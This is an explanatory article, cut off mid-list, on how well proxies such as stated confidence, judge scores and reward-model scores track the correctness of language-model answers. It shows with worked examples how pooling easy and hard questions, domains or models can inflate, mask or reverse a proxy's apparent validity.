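# How the validity of response-quality proxies varies across domains and question difficulty

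## Quality proxies and how their validity is measured

A quality proxy is a measurable signal that evaluators use instead of checking whether a response is correct. Checking requires an answer key, a program that tests the output, or an expert's time, and none of these is available for much of what people ask language models. Evaluators therefore use signals that are easier to obtain, such as the model's stated confidence, a second model's score for the answer, or the answer's length. They have to test whether such a signal can substitute for correctness, and the result often differs between easy and hard questions.

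In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had language models mark 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on diverse topics. They tested 60 judges, covering every combination of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The verdicts were right 96.5% of the time overall, but only about 64% of the time (chance is 50%) on 47 of the 600 questions, about 8% of the test. Those 47 questions accounted for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors.

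The 47 questions are those on which fewer than 90% of the judges agreed, so they are by definition the hardest for the judges. For all the other questions, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. The judges also had the reference answer, which an evaluator who needs a proxy usually lacks. Having it probably raised their scores. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on tasks where a model must call software tools, a GPT-5 judge's alignment with an automatic check on hard tasks fell from 76.9% to 73.3% without the reference. Even so, the 96.5% figure alone would not show where the errors were.

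### The main proxies

- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes about its own answer, usually because the prompt asks for a probability. The scale is coarser than it looks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that on one of their tests the models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of reports. A variant called P(True) shows the model its finished answer and asks whether it is correct.
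- Token probability comes from inside the model. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over a response gives a score. The score also depends on the form of the text: Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found higher certainty on digits, symbols and punctuation than on ordinary words in all five models they tested.
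- Agreement between samples is the share of responses that give the most common answer when someone puts the same question to a model many times.
- A judge score is a mark or verdict from a second model. The judge may work out its own answer and compare, and then its mark is only as good as that answer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) looked at correct responses that judges had rejected on hard problems and found a mistake in the judge's own reference answer in 39.1% of them.
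- A reward-model score comes from a model trained to give better responses higher numbers. Developers use it in training and to pick the best of several drafts.
- Fluency is how smoothly the text reads. A common machine measure is perplexity, which is low when each token was easy to predict from the ones before it, so this proxy overlaps with token probability.
- Length is a count of words or tokens. It leaks into judge scores too, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

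### Discrimination and calibration

Researchers check whether a proxy works by using questions whose answers they know. Each response to these questions has a correctness label, called the ground truth, which usually comes from an answer key, a test or an expert. Validity is how well the proxy tracks that label for a specified use and set of questions. A stratum is a group of questions that researchers analyse separately, such as one domain or one band of difficulty.

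The most familiar measure is correlation. If a correct response counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, the ordinary correlation coefficient becomes

r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean proxy scores of correct and incorrect responses, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of responses that are correct. The last factor makes r awkward for comparing strata. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses form two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart. If half the responses are correct, r is 0.45. If 95% are correct, r drops to 0.21, although the proxy separates right from wrong exactly as well as before. Some researchers use the Spearman version, which replaces scores by their ranks. With it Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness,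 depending on the model, the prompt and the test.

Discrimination is how well a proxy ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one correct and one incorrect response at random, with scores S₊ and S₋. The AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with half credit for a tie:

AUROC = Pr(S₊ > S₋) + ½ Pr(S₊ = S₋)

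*SanSi* (2026) describes a pairwise scoring method that compares every correct response with every incorrect one. Each pair counts as 1 if the proxy scores the correct response higher, ½ if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise, and the result is the average over all pairs. A value of 0.5 means the proxy gives no information, and a value below 0.5 means it tends to score incorrect responses higher. The half credit matters for stated confidence, where ties are common. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) omits it from the formula. This makes no difference when there are no ties, but a model that put "95%" on every answer would get 0 instead of 0.5.

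The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the AUROC for this reason, since stated confidence can be too high and still put answers in the right order. The AUROC also requires some wrong answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on specialist medical questions, reports it only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers. GPT-6 Luna made four errors in each language of one exam, which was too few to assess.

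Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, write perfect calibration as Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from that ideal. One sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by nₘ, the number of answers in the bin:

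ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins plus one for claims of exactly 100%; other bins would give a somewhat different figure. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so they also report

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Across their question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. Average overconfidence can be zero even when the expected calibration error (ECE) is large, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others.

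Discrimination and calibration can come apart completely. Take five answers, three of them correct, and two proxies:

| Answer | Correct? | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Overconfidence | | 0 | 0.37 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 |

Proxy A is perfectly calibrated because it assigns 60% to every answer and 60% of the answers are correct, but it is useless for finding the two wrong ones. Proxy B ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, although its scores average 97% and only 60% of the answers are correct. B is more useful because someone with ground truth for a sample of answers can rescale its scores, while rescaling A's would still leave every answer with the same score.

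Real systems show milder versions of both. In the rheumatology tests, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331, so it resembled B. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma-3-27B with a medically tuned version on the Spanish residency examination. The tuned version's ECE was 0.026 lower, but its AUROC was almost the same (a difference of +0.002, with an interval from −0.025 to +0.028). Its confidence was closer to its accuracy, but would not have helped a doctor spot its wrong answers any better.

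### Valid for which questions, and for what

A validity figure measured on one set of questions may not hold for another. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured the same confidence signal on several sets of medical questions. Its AUROC was 0.891 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 0.506 on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions. The model answered 14.8% of the specialist questions correctly. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 41.0% of them correctly, but its AUROC there was 0.408, which means its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its correct ones.

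The best proxy also depends on the questions. On 99 trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model's stated confidence and 0.765 for the support its answer had among repeated samples. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found the opposite order for models that search documents to answer a question: for GPT-5, agreement between runs scored 0.734 and stated confidence 0.547. The studies differ in more than their questions, though. In the trivia study the model stated its confidence along with its answer, while Mehta asked for it in a separate call afterwards.

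A proxy's validity depends on how it is used as much as on the questions. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the stated confidence of small open models had an AUROC between 0.527 and 0.683, which is above chance. But the models gave nearly every answer the top score, in some cases 97% of answers, and no threshold can separate answers with identical scores. Proxies have three common uses, and each depends on a different comparison.

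#### Ranking models

To rank models, an evaluator averages each model's proxy scores over a test and compares the averages. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores, but not a bias towards one model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ding found that on average 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on one answer, against 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Ranking by agreement would therefore put GPT-4.1 ahead, even though its majority answers were correct less often (48% against 52%).

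Judges can bias a ranking in a similar way. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that let a wrong answer pass. When they changed the judge model, leniency shifted by up to 56.1 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Such a shift would hardly affect an average over all 600 questions, because so few verdicts are wrong, but it could decide which model ranks higher on the 47 disputed questions, where about a third of the verdicts are wrong.

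#### Choosing among answers to one question

A system that generates ten answers and returns the one with the highest score needs the proxy to separate right from wrong within a single question. A high AUROC over the whole test does not guarantee that. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct and all ten score 1; one response to the hard question is correct and all ten score 0. A random correct response comes from the easy question with probability 0.9, and a random incorrect one from the hard question with probability 0.9, so the correct one wins outright in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Another 18% are ties. The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 over all twenty responses and 0.5 within each question, where every score is the same. (This is a relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole reverses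 inside every group.)

In their measurements, certainty was better at separating questions the model tends to get right from questions it tends to get wrong than at separating good from bad responses to one question. This held for every model and certainty score they tried. Reward models, which developers often use to choose between responses to the same question, vary by subject. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) reports a mean AUROC within each problem of 0.865 in coding and 0.597 in mathematics, and the score did no better than chance on about three in ten of the mathematics problems. However, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions with the same difficulty score and still found an AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. Equal difficulty is a looser condition than the same question, but the result suggests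 that confidence can reflect more than how hard the question is.

One difficulty is that "confidence" can refer to a model's expected accuracy on a question or to the correctness of a single response. If a model solves a question in 70% of its attempts, the first target is 0.7, while the second is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Yang and colleagues show that the same score has different losses against the two targets. Under the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and target, a constant confidence of 0.7 has a loss of 0 against expected accuracy and 0.21 against the correctness of single responses. The difference is the variance of correctness across attempts.

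#### Flagging errors

An evaluator may also set a threshold and send answers that score below it to a human, or have the model decline to answer. This requires strong discrimination across the whole mix of questions the system will receive. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical AUROC values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was about 28% at 0.85 and became negligible only from about 0.95.

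Calibration also matters when the threshold is chosen by treating the score as a probability. In the rheumatology exam, GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were slightly too low, and a threshold of 0.90 set aside 37 Spanish answers, only three of which were wrong. Scores that are too high do more harm. Ding treated agreement of 80% or more as high. GPT-4.1 reached that level on 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

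## How pooling can hide or reverse a relationship

A correlation or an AUROC for a whole test pools the answers to its easy and hard questions. The pooled figure can differ greatly from the figure for either group, and it can show the opposite relationship to the one found in both. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, made up a medical trial with 52 patients. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients survived (62%), against 4 of 7 untreated ones (57%). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients survived (44%), against 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). Treated patients survived more often in both sexes, but when men and women are pooled, the survival rate is 50% for both treated patients (20 of 40) and untreated ones (6 of 12). The advantage disappears because most of the treated patients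 were women, who survived less often with or without treatment, while most of the untreated patients were men.

Blyth, who named the paradox in 1972, described a stronger version. An outcome can be at least as likely with a factor as without it in each of two groups, yet less likely with the factor when the groups are combined.

The best-known real case comes from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975). For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, which was 277 fewer women than equal rates would have given. But when the researchers tested 85 departments separately, only four had a significant bias against women and six had one against men. Women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. When the researchers used each department's admission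 rate to calculate how many women to expect, they found that the university had admitted 60 more than that.

The pooled gap at Berkeley was due to differences in how hard departments were to get into. Differences in question difficulty can have the same effect in tests of a quality proxy.

### The covariance decomposition

Covariance is the numerator of the correlation coefficient, and it splits exactly into a part from within groups and a part from between them. Let S be the proxy score, and let Y be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Let G be the group the question belongs to, such as easy or hard. Write s_G and y_G for the mean score and the accuracy in that group, and s̄ and ȳ for the same means over all responses. Then

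S − s̄ = (S − s_G) + (s_G − s̄)

Y − ȳ = (Y − y_G) + (y_G − ȳ)

The covariance is the average product of these two lines. Multiplying out gives four products. Two of them combine a response's deviation from its group mean with the group's deviation from the overall mean, and these average to zero, because the deviations inside any group cancel out. The other two make up the law of total covariance:

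Cov(S, Y) = E[Cov(S, Y | G)] + Cov(s_G, y_G)

The within-group term, E[Cov(S, Y | G)], is the average covariance inside the groups, weighted by group size. The between-group term, Cov(s_G, y_G), is the covariance of the group means. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses the law of total covariance to separate how well a judge model picks the better response to a prompt from how well it agrees with the reference labels about which prompts get good responses.

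For two groups that make up shares w and 1 − w of the responses, the between-group term is

w(1 − w) × (s₁ − s₂) × (y₁ − y₂)

Difficulty affects this term directly because accuracy is lower on hard questions, more or less by definition. If the average score is also lower on hard questions, the term is positive, whether or not the score predicts which answers within a group are correct. If the average score is the same in both groups, the term is zero. If the score is higher on hard questions, as length would be when hard questions get longer answers, the term is negative and the proxy looks worse in the pooled data than it is within the groups.

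The law applies to covariances. A correlation also divides by the standard deviations, which differ between groups, so the pooled correlation does not split this neatly.

### A full reversal

Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and labels each answer as high or low confidence.

| Stratum | High confidence | Low confidence | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
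| Easy | 720 of 800 correct (90%) | 190 of 200 correct (95%) | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| Hard | 40 of 200 correct (20%) | 240 of 800 correct (30%) | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Pooled | 760 of 1,000 correct (76%) | 430 of 1,000 correct (43%) | +0.34 | 0.67 |

High-confidence answers are correct less often than low-confidence ones on both easy questions (90% versus 95%) and hard questions (20% versus 30%), but 33 percentage points more often in the pooled data. The reversal occurs because each pooled rate is weighted by the share of easy and hard questions in its group. Four in five high-confidence answers are to easy questions, so their pooled rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Four in five low-confidence answers are to hard questions, so their pooled rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%.

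With high confidence coded as 1 and low confidence as 0, the covariance is −0.008 in the easy stratum and −0.016 in the hard one, so the within-group term of the decomposition is −0.012. The between-group term is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.91 − 0.28) = 0.0945, almost eight times as large in magnitude. The pooled covariance is the sum of the two terms, 0.0825.

Pooling distorts the AUROC in a similar way. In 68% of the pairs it compares, the correct answer is to an easy question and the incorrect one is to a hard question. The AUROC on those pairs alone is 0.78, which raises the pooled AUROC above 0.5 even though it is below 0.5 on pairs from within a single stratum.

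Comparing high- and low-confidence answers on the same mix of questions would expose the problem. If half the questions at each confidence level were easy and half were hard, high-confidence answers would be right 55% of the time and low-confidence answers 62.5%. Changing the mix of questions on the whole test would not expose it, because with the same rates in each stratum, the pooled relationship stays positive as long as easy questions make up between about 4% and 98% of the test.

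### A masked failure

A proxy can also work on most of a test and fail on a small part of it. In this example only 100 of the 1,000 questions are hard.

| Stratum | High confidence | Low confidence | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 665 of 700 correct (95%) | 140 of 200 correct (70%) | +0.34 | 0.73 |
| Hard | 12 of 60 correct (20%) | 14 of 40 correct (35%) | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Pooled | 677 of 760 correct (89%) | 154 of 240 correct (64%) | +0.28 | 0.66 |

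The pooled row shows a positive relationship between confidence and correctness, which roughly holds for nine in ten questions. But 48 of the 83 high-confidence errors are on the hard questions, where high-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong than low-confidence ones.

Pooling hides the failure on hard questions here mostly because the easy stratum is larger. The easy questions contribute 0.039 to the pooled covariance of 0.045, the hard ones −0.004 and the between-group term 0.010. Removing the between-group term would not reveal the failure, because the within-group term averages over both strata and remains positive. An evaluator has to look at the hard stratum separately. This becomes easier to neglect as models improve and fewer questions in a fixed test are hard for them.

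Looking at the hard questions separately may not settle the matter either. With 60 answers in one confidence group and 40 in the other, a 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from 33 points in favour of low confidence to 3 points in favour of high confidence. That is enough to doubt the proxy on hard questions, but not to conclude that higher confidence goes with worse answers. Bickel and colleagues had the same problem with departments to which very few women applied.

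### Conditions for reversal and for weakening

In a full reversal, the proxy is related to accuracy in one direction within every stratum and in the opposite direction in the pooled data. The pooled relationship can be positive while the within-stratum relationships are negative only if difficulty lowers both the proxy score and accuracy enough for the between-group term to outweigh the within-group term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the general result that an association cannot reverse if group membership is unrelated to the factor under study, which here is the proxy.

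Comparing the ranges of the stratum rates can also rule out a reversal. Each pooled rate must lie between the lowest and highest of its stratum rates. So if high confidence is better in each stratum, and high-confidence answers to hard questions are right more often than low-confidence answers to easy ones, no mix of questions can make high confidence look worse overall. In the reversal example, the ranges are 20% to 90% and 30% to 95%, which overlap almost completely, so a reversal remains possible.

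Full reversals are probably uncommon. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That figure is a poor guide to how often proxies reverse, though, because a table of confidence, correctness and difficulty isn't random. Difficulty strongly affects accuracy and often affects confidence as well.

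For the relationship to reverse in one stratum, as in the masked failure, the proxy only has to behave differently on different questions. This differs from Simpson's paradox, which requires the relationship to reverse in all the subgroups. The between-group term can be zero, in which case the sign of the pooled relationship depends on how strong the relationship is in each stratum and how large the strata are. Opposite failures can also cancel out. In an invented example from Bickel and colleagues, one department admits 50 too few women and another admits 50 too many, so their combined measure of bias is zero.

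In a milder case than reversal, the proxy is associated with quality in the right direction in every stratum, but less strongly than in the pooled data. Any positive between-group term makes the pooled covariance larger than the average covariance within strata. When the pooled association is stronger or weaker than the association in every group, statisticians call this the amalgamation paradox. It is more general and more common than a reversal.

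Between weakening and reversal is the case where a relationship appears in the pooled data but not within the groups. People who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake with a headache, but among people who drank the same amount, the association disappears. The two-question example from Zhou and colleagues has the same structure.

These effects can also occur when the proxy is continuous. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) point out in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* that controlling for a third variable can reverse, diminish or enhance an association between continuous variables. However, a smaller correlation within a stratum is weak evidence that the proxy is worse there, because the scores may vary less.

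### Pooling over questions, domains and models

The decomposition works for any grouping, and one can apply it repeatedly. For a single model that answers each question several times, with the questions sorted into domains, the pooled covariance is the sum of three parts:

- the covariance of the domain means;
- the average covariance of the question means within a domain;
- the average covariance among responses to the same question.

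A proxy can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* describes the general mistake as drawing conclusions from one level to another, such as from populations to subgroups or from subgroups to individuals.

Pooling over questions mixes the ability to tell hard questions from easy ones with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Pooling over domains adds differences that may be largely unrelated to difficulty within a domain. For example, a model might state higher confidence in law than in chemistry because legal writing contains more confident phrasing. Such differences can exaggerate or hide a signal's relationship with the outcome. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined signals inside a model as it processed text in African languages. Controlling for language cut one signal's correlation with the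 outcome from +0.296 to +0.061 and strengthened another's from −0.009 to −0.127. Selecting signals by pooled correlation would have kept the first and discarded the second.

Pooling over models adds each model's habits. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had produced an answer than to whether the answer was correct. Such differences can hide a good proxy as easily as they can flatter a bad one. Take two models that answer 100 questions each:

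| Model | Correct answers | Confidence when correct | Incorrect answers | Confidence when incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95% | 50 | 90% |
| B | 90 | 80% | 10 | 70% |

Within each model, the AUROC is 1 because every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one. The AUROC is 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when the answers are pooled across models, because model A's errors have higher confidence than model B's correct answers. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled figure would discard confidence as a signal, even though it identifies every error once the model is known.

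An average over models can hide disagreement too. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 13 models were on average 0.005 more confident in their correct decisions than in their incorrect ones. But in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more confident when wrong.

### When the pooled figure is the right one

Pooled figures can be more useful than stratified ones when difficulty is unknown. Suppose an evaluator receives a random answer from the mix in the reversal example and does not know whether the question was easy. A high-confidence answer is right 76% of the time and a low-confidence answer 43% of the time, so sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer makes sense. Confidence is informative here because it is correlated with difficulty.

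Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, makes the same point with an invented drug that harms both men and women. Men recover more often than women and are also more likely to take the drug. So if a patient's sex is unknown, one who took the drug is more likely to recover than one who didn't, even though the drug does harm.

An evaluator who knows a question's difficulty should use the figures for that stratum instead of the pooled ones. The pooled figures also hold only for the mix of easy and hard questions that produced them. If just 10% of the questions were easy, high-confidence answers would be right 42% of the time and low-confidence answers 32%. An evaluator who still expected the 76% from the balanced test would greatly overestimate the accuracy of high-confidence answers.

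In other cases too, the choice between a within-question and a global measure depends on the use. Choosing among answers to one question calls for the within-question measure. Landesberg accepts that a global measure can be appropriate for comparing whole models over many prompts.

#### Common causes and consequences

These uses all rely on the proxy's value without trying to change it. A developer who plans to change it, for example by training a model to score higher, needs to know whether the change would make answers more accurate. That is a causal question, and the developer cannot tell from the data alone which table to use to answer it.

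Pearl gives a rule for choosing between grouped and pooled data when no other variable confounds the comparison. If the grouping variable is a common cause of the factor and the outcome, the grouped data give the right answer. Sex is such a variable if it affects both who takes a drug and who recovers. If the grouping variable is a consequence of the factor, the pooled data give the right answer. The standard example is blood pressure after treatment. A drug may work by lowering it, so comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would remove part of the drug's effect.

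The table for the full reversal fits both situations if its columns stand for short and long answers instead of high and low confidence. Suppose a developer wants to know whether telling the model to answer briefly would make it more accurate.

- If the rows are still easy and hard questions, difficulty affects both length and accuracy, and the instruction cannot change it. The developer should compare within the rows. At equal difficulty short answers are right less often, by 7.5 percentage points on average, so the instruction would do harm.
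- If the rows are answers without and with a digression, the row is a consequence of length. Short answers digress less, and digressions lead to errors. Avoiding them is one of the ways in which short answers help, so the developer should use the pooled rates of 76% and 43%.

Every number is the same in the two cases. The developer has to know how the data came about.

The encyclopedia describes an objection to Pearl's account by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, who note that the paradox is just as surprising with red and blue marbles of two sizes in two bags, where nothing causes anything. They dispute his explanation of why people find the reversal surprising, which does not undermine his rule for causal questions. But the marbles are a good model of an evaluator who only sorts answers by confidence, because the evaluator does not change the confidence and needs only the share of correct answers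 in each pile.

#### Groups that create a relationship

Splitting data into groups can also produce an association that is absent from the pooled data. Simpson showed this with the numbers from his medical trial, relabelled as a pack of cards. A baby has played with the pack and dirtied some cards, preferring red cards to black and court cards (kings, queens and knaves) to plain ones. Among both the dirty and the clean cards, red cards are more likely than black cards to be plain. In the full pack, colour and rank are unrelated, and Simpson considers this the sensible answer. Sorting the cards by dirtiness creates the association because colour and rank both affected which cards the baby dirtied.

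The equivalent mistake with a proxy is to group responses by something that depends on both the score and correctness. Suppose there are 400 answers, with 100 in each combination of high or low confidence and right or wrong, so confidence does not predict correctness. If a dataset keeps only answers that the model was confident in or a reviewer marked correct, it excludes the 100 low-confidence wrong answers. Among the remaining 300, half of the high-confidence answers and all of the low-confidence answers are correct, so higher confidence appears to predict lower accuracy.

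An evaluator needs a reason for choosing particular strata, preferably one written down before seeing the results, such as a difference in difficulty that will also matter in use. Searching the data for a revealing split does not protect against a misleading conclusion. Dai and Wang (2025) prove in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* that for any two unequal success rates, there are possible data in which a further factor reverses their order in both of its groups, another factor reverses it back, and so on without limit. The possibility of a reversal is therefore not evidence against a pooled result.

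Searching through many strata will also turn up reversals by chance. In the Berkeley data, the department with the strongest bias against women had a result that would occur by chance only 0.069% of the time. But Bickel and colleagues examined 85 departments, and the probability that at least one would look that biased by chance was about 5.7%.

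## Pooled and within-question results compared

In studies that report both a pooled and a within-question correlation, the within-question correlation is usually weaker. Few studies find that the correlation changes sign within groups, and most of those that do group the data by model, language or user instead of by question.

### Judge scores

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and had GPT-5 score four responses to each prompt on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B produced two of the responses with the same instructions and a third with different instructions, and the larger Llama-405B produced the fourth. Each response also had a reference label between 0 and 1.

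The judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 over all responses, but only at 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's mean from both. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The within-prompt part of the pooled correlation is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, by the covariance decomposition. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

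To measure that choice, Landesberg defines recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random pick)

The judge's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, where a random pick would manage about 25%.

There is a simple reason to expect a figure of this size. Suppose that scores and quality within a prompt are normally distributed, with correlation r and no ties. A response whose score is one standard deviation above the prompt's mean is then, on average, r standard deviations above the mean in quality. Picking the top score therefore yields r times the gain from picking the best response, so recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts, and they stay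 close to this rule:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt one for every judge. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4 slightly ahead of GPT-4.1-mini, while the within-prompt correlation has them the other way round. (Sonnet had the higher recovery, so the rule is only approximate.)

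Rescaling the scores does not help with selection. When Landesberg fitted the five judges' scores to the labels with a curve that never reverses their order, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

#### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 0–100 scale. As a result, 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores, although only 16.1% had equal labels. When the scores differed, the better response had the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip lowers this to 55.2%.

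Landesberg attributes much of this to the coarse scale. But in the paper's own simulation, cutting continuous scores into 20 bins lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, which suggests the scale had a smaller effect. More likely, the judge did not use the available scale points to separate similar responses.

When the same judge compared two responses directly, the tie rate on 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The judge could tell apart many responses it had scored equally. Among the 3,662 pairs with equal scores where the labels ranked one response higher, it chose a side in 97.9%, with 78.5% accuracy.

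That gain may not carry over to larger sets of candidates. Some of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response alongside an ordinary one, which made the choice easy. When Landesberg had judges compare all four responses to a prompt pair by pair, recovery was worse than with plain scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21% in the main test that the two figures are probably not comparable.

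#### What the labels were

Landesberg calls the reference labels an "oracle" but does not say who or what assigned them, only that they came with the released responses. An earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), describes what looks like the same benchmark, with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five sources of responses. Its labels were scores from the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg later used as the judge. If Landesberg reused those labels, the main result measures how well one set of GPT-5 scores agrees with another. A remark in the later paper implies that the labels came from humans instead, but neither kind of label would be ground truth about correctness.

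A smaller test in the same paper is therefore more relevant to the validity of quality proxies. It used 512 mathematics questions, with 32 responses to each marked right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within questions, and recovery was 30%. Pooling inflated the correlation less here because 70% of the variance in correctness was between responses to the same question, compared with 19% for the chat labels.

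The mix still has some effect on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because some comparisons are much easier than others. The benchmark has a fifth, deliberately bad response to each prompt. When Landesberg included it, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four ordinary responses.

### Selecting across prompts

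The between-prompt part of a score is useful for selecting responses across prompts, for example when a developer scores a large pool of responses and keeps the top 30% as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six open reward models on this task with 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each reward-model score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but it removes most of the information about which prompts have good responses.

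The subtraction lowered the average score of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Before the subtraction, the selected sets averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. On a test where a program checks whether a response followed its instructions, the subtraction also lowered compliance among the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points.

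One training experiment showed the same conflict between pooled and within-prompt results. The reward model with the highest within-prompt accuracy (76.1%, against 75.3% for a second model) selected a set rated 0.118 points lower than the second model's set. The second model had also learned each prompt's average rating during training. A developer who compares reward models only within prompts may therefore choose the wrong one for filtering data.

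### Translation metrics

Machine translation researchers met this problem earlier, because the yearly metrics competition of the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) scores many systems' translations of the same texts. A translation metric is a quality proxy: a program that scores translations. The competition compares each metric's scores with those of human raters, who mark the errors in each translation and weight them by severity.

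With N systems and M source segments (usually sentences or short passages), there are N × M translations. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, describe three ways to correlate the two sets of scores:

- No grouping: one correlation over all N × M translations.
- Group by item: a correlation among the N translations of each segment, averaged over segments.
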